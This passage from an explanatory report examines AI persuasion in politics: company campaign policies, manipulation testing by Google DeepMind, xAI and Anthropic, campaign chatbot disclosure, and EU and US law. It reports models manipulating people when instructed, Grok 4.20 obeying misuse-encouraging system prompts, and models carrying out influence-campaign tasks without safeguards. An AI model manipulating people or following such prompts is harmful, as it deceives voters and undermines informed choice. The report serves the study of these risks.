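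OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits political campaigning with the company's products, including "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Nobody may use its models to run a chatbot that talks with voters, automate campaign texts, decide which voter gets which message, or write fake comments. Campaigns may use them to summarise polls or to draft a speech that a person will deliver. OpenAI also refuses political adverts on its platform, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

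In 2024 OpenAI said it would not allow campaign applications until it knew how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. It now justifies the limits differently, saying they give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt.

The definition leaves out much of what researchers have tested. A chatbot that argues for rent caps when none is on the ballot is not campaigning for a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI also bans lobbying, but it is less clear whether the ban covers an issue campaign aimed at the public.

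Anthropic's rules are narrower than OpenAI's. Anthropic used to have a broader ban, but users said it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It now prohibits political uses that are deceptive or disruptive, or that involve targeting voters. A campaign chatbot that is labeled as AI and doesn't use voters' profiles might therefore be acceptable under Anthropic's rules but not OpenAI's.

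OpenAI turns away all campaigns, so it doesn't have to judge which ones are honest. However, a rich campaign can hire engineers to run an open model instead, while a tenants' group may have no alternative. Anthropic permits more speech but has to decide what counts as deceptive.

#### Contested topics

Companies also instruct their models on how to answer political questions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them to be objective by default. According to OpenAI, they should not "conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge" a user in a particular direction. This comes closer to a ban on selective evidence than any of the laws discussed below. But objectivity is only the default, and OpenAI says that users stay in control, so someone who asks for a one-sided essay can presumably still get one.

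Anthropic trains its Claude models to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, and repeats the instruction in the system prompt on its own website. Before each launch it tests whether they do, and a model that writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one scores poorly. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like other tests that compare paired answers, this one can't detect facts the model omits from both answers.

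A business that builds on a model can write its own system prompt, and better models may follow a harmful one more faithfully. xAI reports in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32% of tests, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI describes this as a side effect of training the model to follow system prompts better. The same tendency would make it easier for a business to slant an assistant's answers.

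### Whether safety frameworks track persuasion

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, a 2023 beta, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. It reserved its highest persuasion rating for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

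In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The company said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that much of the response has to come from society, but did not think this excused the company. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules.

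OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. The California law is mainly about incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which a manipulated election normally wouldn't. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. OpenAI therefore seems to have brought persuasion back more because of European law than because it changed its mind.

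OpenAI set three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, the new category. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

There is a case for relying on monitoring after release, because a charity and a covert operation can use the same persuasive skill, and no test before release can show who will use the model. But monitoring finds people who break the rules, so it would not reveal how far a model shifts its users' views when nobody breaks any, for example when the model has picked up a slant in training.

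In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm unless extra safeguards are in place. Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* of April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. The company still marks the level as exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because it thinks the harm would develop slowly enough for society to defend itself.

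The threshold covers only part of what people object to in manipulation. Google DeepMind adopts El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and says that its framework deals with outcomes. An assistant that deceived millions of people without causing a measurable disaster would stay below the threshold. The company also judges its own models. The newsletter frontierrisk criticises this in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, though it calls the update an improvement.

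### How companies test persuasion before release

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, others with a model given no such instructions, and a third group got material that did not involve AI. The researchers measured how often the model tried manipulative tactics and whether it changed what people believed and did, such as how they invested in a simulation.

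The models manipulated most when told to and were least effective on health. Success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a reassuring result on investments is weak evidence about elections. Google DeepMind has published the materials, so outsiders can repeat the method.

Google DeepMind's tests found that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than non-AI material did, but not significantly more than earlier models. It stayed below the level that triggers a closer review. A comparison with earlier models shows only whether the risk has grown since the last release, so a company could approve a long series of models that each persuade slightly better than the one before.

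xAI uses a game called MakeMeSay. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns, without saying the word itself and without the other model guessing it. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a smaller Grok model, and xAI concluded that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4, which won 13%, raised belief in conspiracy theories by 20.9 points in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. The game measures how well a model can trick another model into saying a word, and a low score evidently doesn't mean that a model can't persuade people.

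Anthropic tests whether its models will help with influence operations by simulating conversations that copy a bad actor's step-by-step tactics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94%. An operator can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic's account monitoring might catch someone who keeps trying.

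The company has also tested whether a model can plan and run an influence campaign by itself. Its latest models refused almost every task when their safeguards were on. Only Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without safeguards. Anthropic thinks such a campaign would still need substantial human direction.

Outside researchers have also tested whether models agree to persuade at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked newly released models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. This doesn't conflict with Google's own report on Gemini 3 Pro, which was about how well the model manipulates people. A company needs both tests, because a moderately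 persuasive model that never refuses may do more harm than a very persuasive one that usually refuses.

### What campaigns owe voters

Campaigns can choose to tell voters that they are talking with AI, but the wording matters. CBS News tried a demonstration chatbot for an imaginary Trump campaign. The chatbot introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team" and described itself as a "digital assistant" only when the reporter asked whether a campaign worker was writing. A voter could easily take "agent" to mean a person. A clear notice would identify the writer as an AI and name its campaign in the first message.

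Vetted source material makes false claims less likely but leaves out the other side's case. A campaign could also load independent sources for balance, but no rule requires it to.

Voters probably know least about what happens to the transcripts. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes of texting, told his firm's chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism. She said she had never told anyone before. The chatbot had introduced itself as a digital assistant, but Santalucia was watching the exchange as it happened. People may tell a machine things they would never tell a canvasser because nobody seems to be listening.

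A reasonable rule on transcripts would require the chatbot to tell users that staff can read the conversation, limit how long the campaign keeps it, and forbid the vendor to reuse it for other clients. EU data protection law already treats political opinions as especially sensitive. California's consumer privacy law applies to for-profit businesses, so it generally doesn't cover a campaign itself. A strict deletion rule, however, would remove the transcripts needed to check what the chatbot told people.

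#### US law on telling voters

Most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with an AI, and no general federal law does either. In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on robocalls, so callers usually need consent. The ruling does not cover written texts.

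A California law that took effect in 2019 bans using a bot to influence a vote "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". Campaigns can comply by disclosing that the bot is a bot. But the law applies to bots on websites, apps and social networks, so a campaign could argue that it doesn't cover ordinary text messages. A prosecutor would also have to prove intent to deceive, which is hard if the chatbot never mentions whether it is human.

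### What platforms could do

Unlike campaign chatbots, the networks of fake personas behind a synthetic consensus have no known owner, so proposals for dealing with them mostly concern platforms. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that platforms watch for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, and that audits of how well this detection works be published. Platforms would look at behaviour, so nobody would have to decide which opinions are true.

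Real people also act together. A tenants' group that asks its members to comment on the same evening will look coordinated, and a swarm can learn to imitate such a group. Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes, because most accounts are genuine. If 10,000 of a million accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real accounts would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 real ones, so more than half of the flagged accounts would be real. If platforms deleted flagged accounts, they would silence many real citizens, and opponents could exploit the system by reporting one another. Asking flagged users for more proof that they are real would do less damage.

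That proof doesn't have to reveal a name. Schroeder and colleagues suggest "verified-yet-anonymous" posting. In one possible version, a trusted body checks once that someone is a real person and issues them a digital credential. When the person joins a platform, their device proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. The platform also receives a code that stays the same for that person on that platform, so it can refuse a second account without knowing who the person is.

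An operator could still rent credentials. If people lent theirs for £20 each, the 60 personas in the rent-cap forum would cost £1,200, which might deter a prankster but would hardly matter to a well-funded campaign. The credential also shows only that a person opened the account, so that person can still post whatever an AI writes. Credentials also disadvantage the many millions of people without identity documents and those who don't trust the issuer. Dissidents are the hardest case, because the issuer may be the government they are criticising.

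Provenance marks record how a file was made. OpenAI attaches two kinds to its images, a hidden watermark that can survive a screenshot and signed information stored with the file. Such marks threaten anonymity only if they also identify the user. They mostly suit pictures, video and sound, and are easily lost from text, which anyone can retype or paraphrase. AI advocates mainly persuade through text, so the marks address only a small part of the problem. If people came to expect them, genuine photographs without a mark might lose credibility.

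Other proposals would make manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that malicious swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. This would hurt companies that sell fake followers and comments, but not a state that runs personas for political reasons. It restricts speech less than removing posts does, although a real creator would lose income if a platform wrongly judged their audience fake. Platforms earn more when engagement looks high, so Schroeder and colleagues would back these rules with penalties, such as cutting offenders off from advertising markets or app stores. They warn that a government could use these penalties against platforms it dislikes.

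Schroeder and colleagues also propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence about influence operations in a standard form and publish verified reports. These would add to the reports that companies such as Meta and Anthropic publish about their own systems. The observatory would need data about users to do this well, so they want it to rely on narrow inputs that protect privacy. Its reports could damage a genuine movement if they wrongly described it as fake, so the observatory would need a quick way to correct mistakes.

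### What the laws cover

The EU has the broadest laws on AI advocates. The table shows their most important terms and whether each rule would stop an advocate that uses only true facts favouring its side.

| Law | Operative terms | Applies from | Reaches true but selective argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that cause or are likely to cause "significant harm" | February 2025 | Probably not |
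| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People must know "that they are interacting with an AI system" | August 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Treats systems for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" as high-risk | December 2027 | Only indirectly |
| EU regulation on political advertising | Requires labels naming the sponsor, and "explicit consent" for targeting with personal data | October 2025 | No |
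| California's bot law | Bans hiding a bot's "artificial identity" to influence a vote | July 2019 | No |
| State laws on political deepfakes | Mostly cover deceptive images, video or sound of candidates | Varies | No |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers political manipulation only if the technique distorts a person's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that changes someone's opinion by citing five favourable studies may meet none of these conditions. Voters would also disagree about whether the resulting vote was a harm. The European Commission's guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, so the article more plausibly applies to covert persuasion by a trusted assistant.

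The transparency duty in Article 50 is much easier to apply. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Published AI text about matters of public interest needs a notice unless a person has reviewed it and taken responsibility for it. This exception is wide, since a campaign that checks its leaflets and takes responsibility for them needs no notice.

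Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, were due to start in August 2026. For systems that aim to influence votes, they will now start on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to tell people that they are talking with an AI started in August 2026 as planned, but systems already on the market got a short extension for adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Human oversight and records might reveal a badly slanted chatbot, but none of these duties requires a campaign to present its opponent's case.

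The EU regulation on political advertising covers messages spread "by any means", including a party's in-house work, so it probably covers a party's own chatbot. If so, the party would have to say who is paying and could not target people by their ethnicity or religion. The regulation does not restrict the content of the argument. It has still hindered political speech, because Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU instead of complying, and small campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters.

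US federal bills have a similar gap. OpenAI supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill targets fake recordings and pictures, so a chatbot that gave a one-sided account of a candidate's real voting record would not break it.

Legislators can write rules against selective evidence, as they have in consumer law. EU law prohibits sellers from misleading customers by omitting "material information" that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. A company that sells a heating system can't advertise its low running costs and hide that it works only in mild weather. No comparable rule applies to politics, so a party that promotes a rent cap can leave out the fall in construction.

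### The free-speech objection

Political argument has the strongest legal protection of any speech in the United States, and critics of these rules say that using an AI to write it should make no difference. People who write badly or speak the local language poorly may benefit most from an AI advocate. Listeners also lose if a law keeps arguments from them. Above all, a government that can punish "manipulation" can decide that its opponents are guilty of it.

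American courts have repeatedly ruled against limits on political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Federal appeals courts have struck down state bans on false campaign statements in Minnesota and Ohio. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI content in elections, which he called "a hammer instead of a scalpel". A law requiring every campaign chatbot to be accurate would probably fail in court too.

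Defenders of regulation reply that the least intrusive rules do not forbid any argument. A campaign that has to say "this is an AI" can still say whatever else it likes, and the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for political adverts by eight votes to one in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010). But the court has also limited what the state can make speakers say, so disclosure rules can still go too far. The evidence on labels suggests that a notice weakens persuasion only a little unless it also reveals a motive, so disclosure rules may offer little protection even if courts uphold them.

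The objection is weaker against a rule banning fake personas. The woman in Ohio hid her name, but she did not pretend to be 60 of her neighbours. The rule still lets the operator make the same argument once, and it protects other speakers, whose real agreement or disagreement is obscured by fake supporters. Enforcement is harder to reconcile with free speech, because platforms must sometimes check real people to find the fake ones.

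The objection is strongest for selective argument. A legal duty of completeness would make a court or regulator decide which facts about rent caps matter, and voters disagree about that. The consumer rule works because a buyer and a judge can usually agree on what a heating system has to do.

A law could allow campaign chatbots to argue selectively but require campaigns to file the chatbots' instructions and source material with an election authority, which would publish them. The EU's advertising regulation similarly provides for a public archive of online political adverts. Publication would let journalists and opponents see and answer the material, even though the conversations stayed private. Campaigns would have to reveal part of their strategy, and small ones would need help with the paperwork. Filing would also not address a general assistant whose owner denies having a position.
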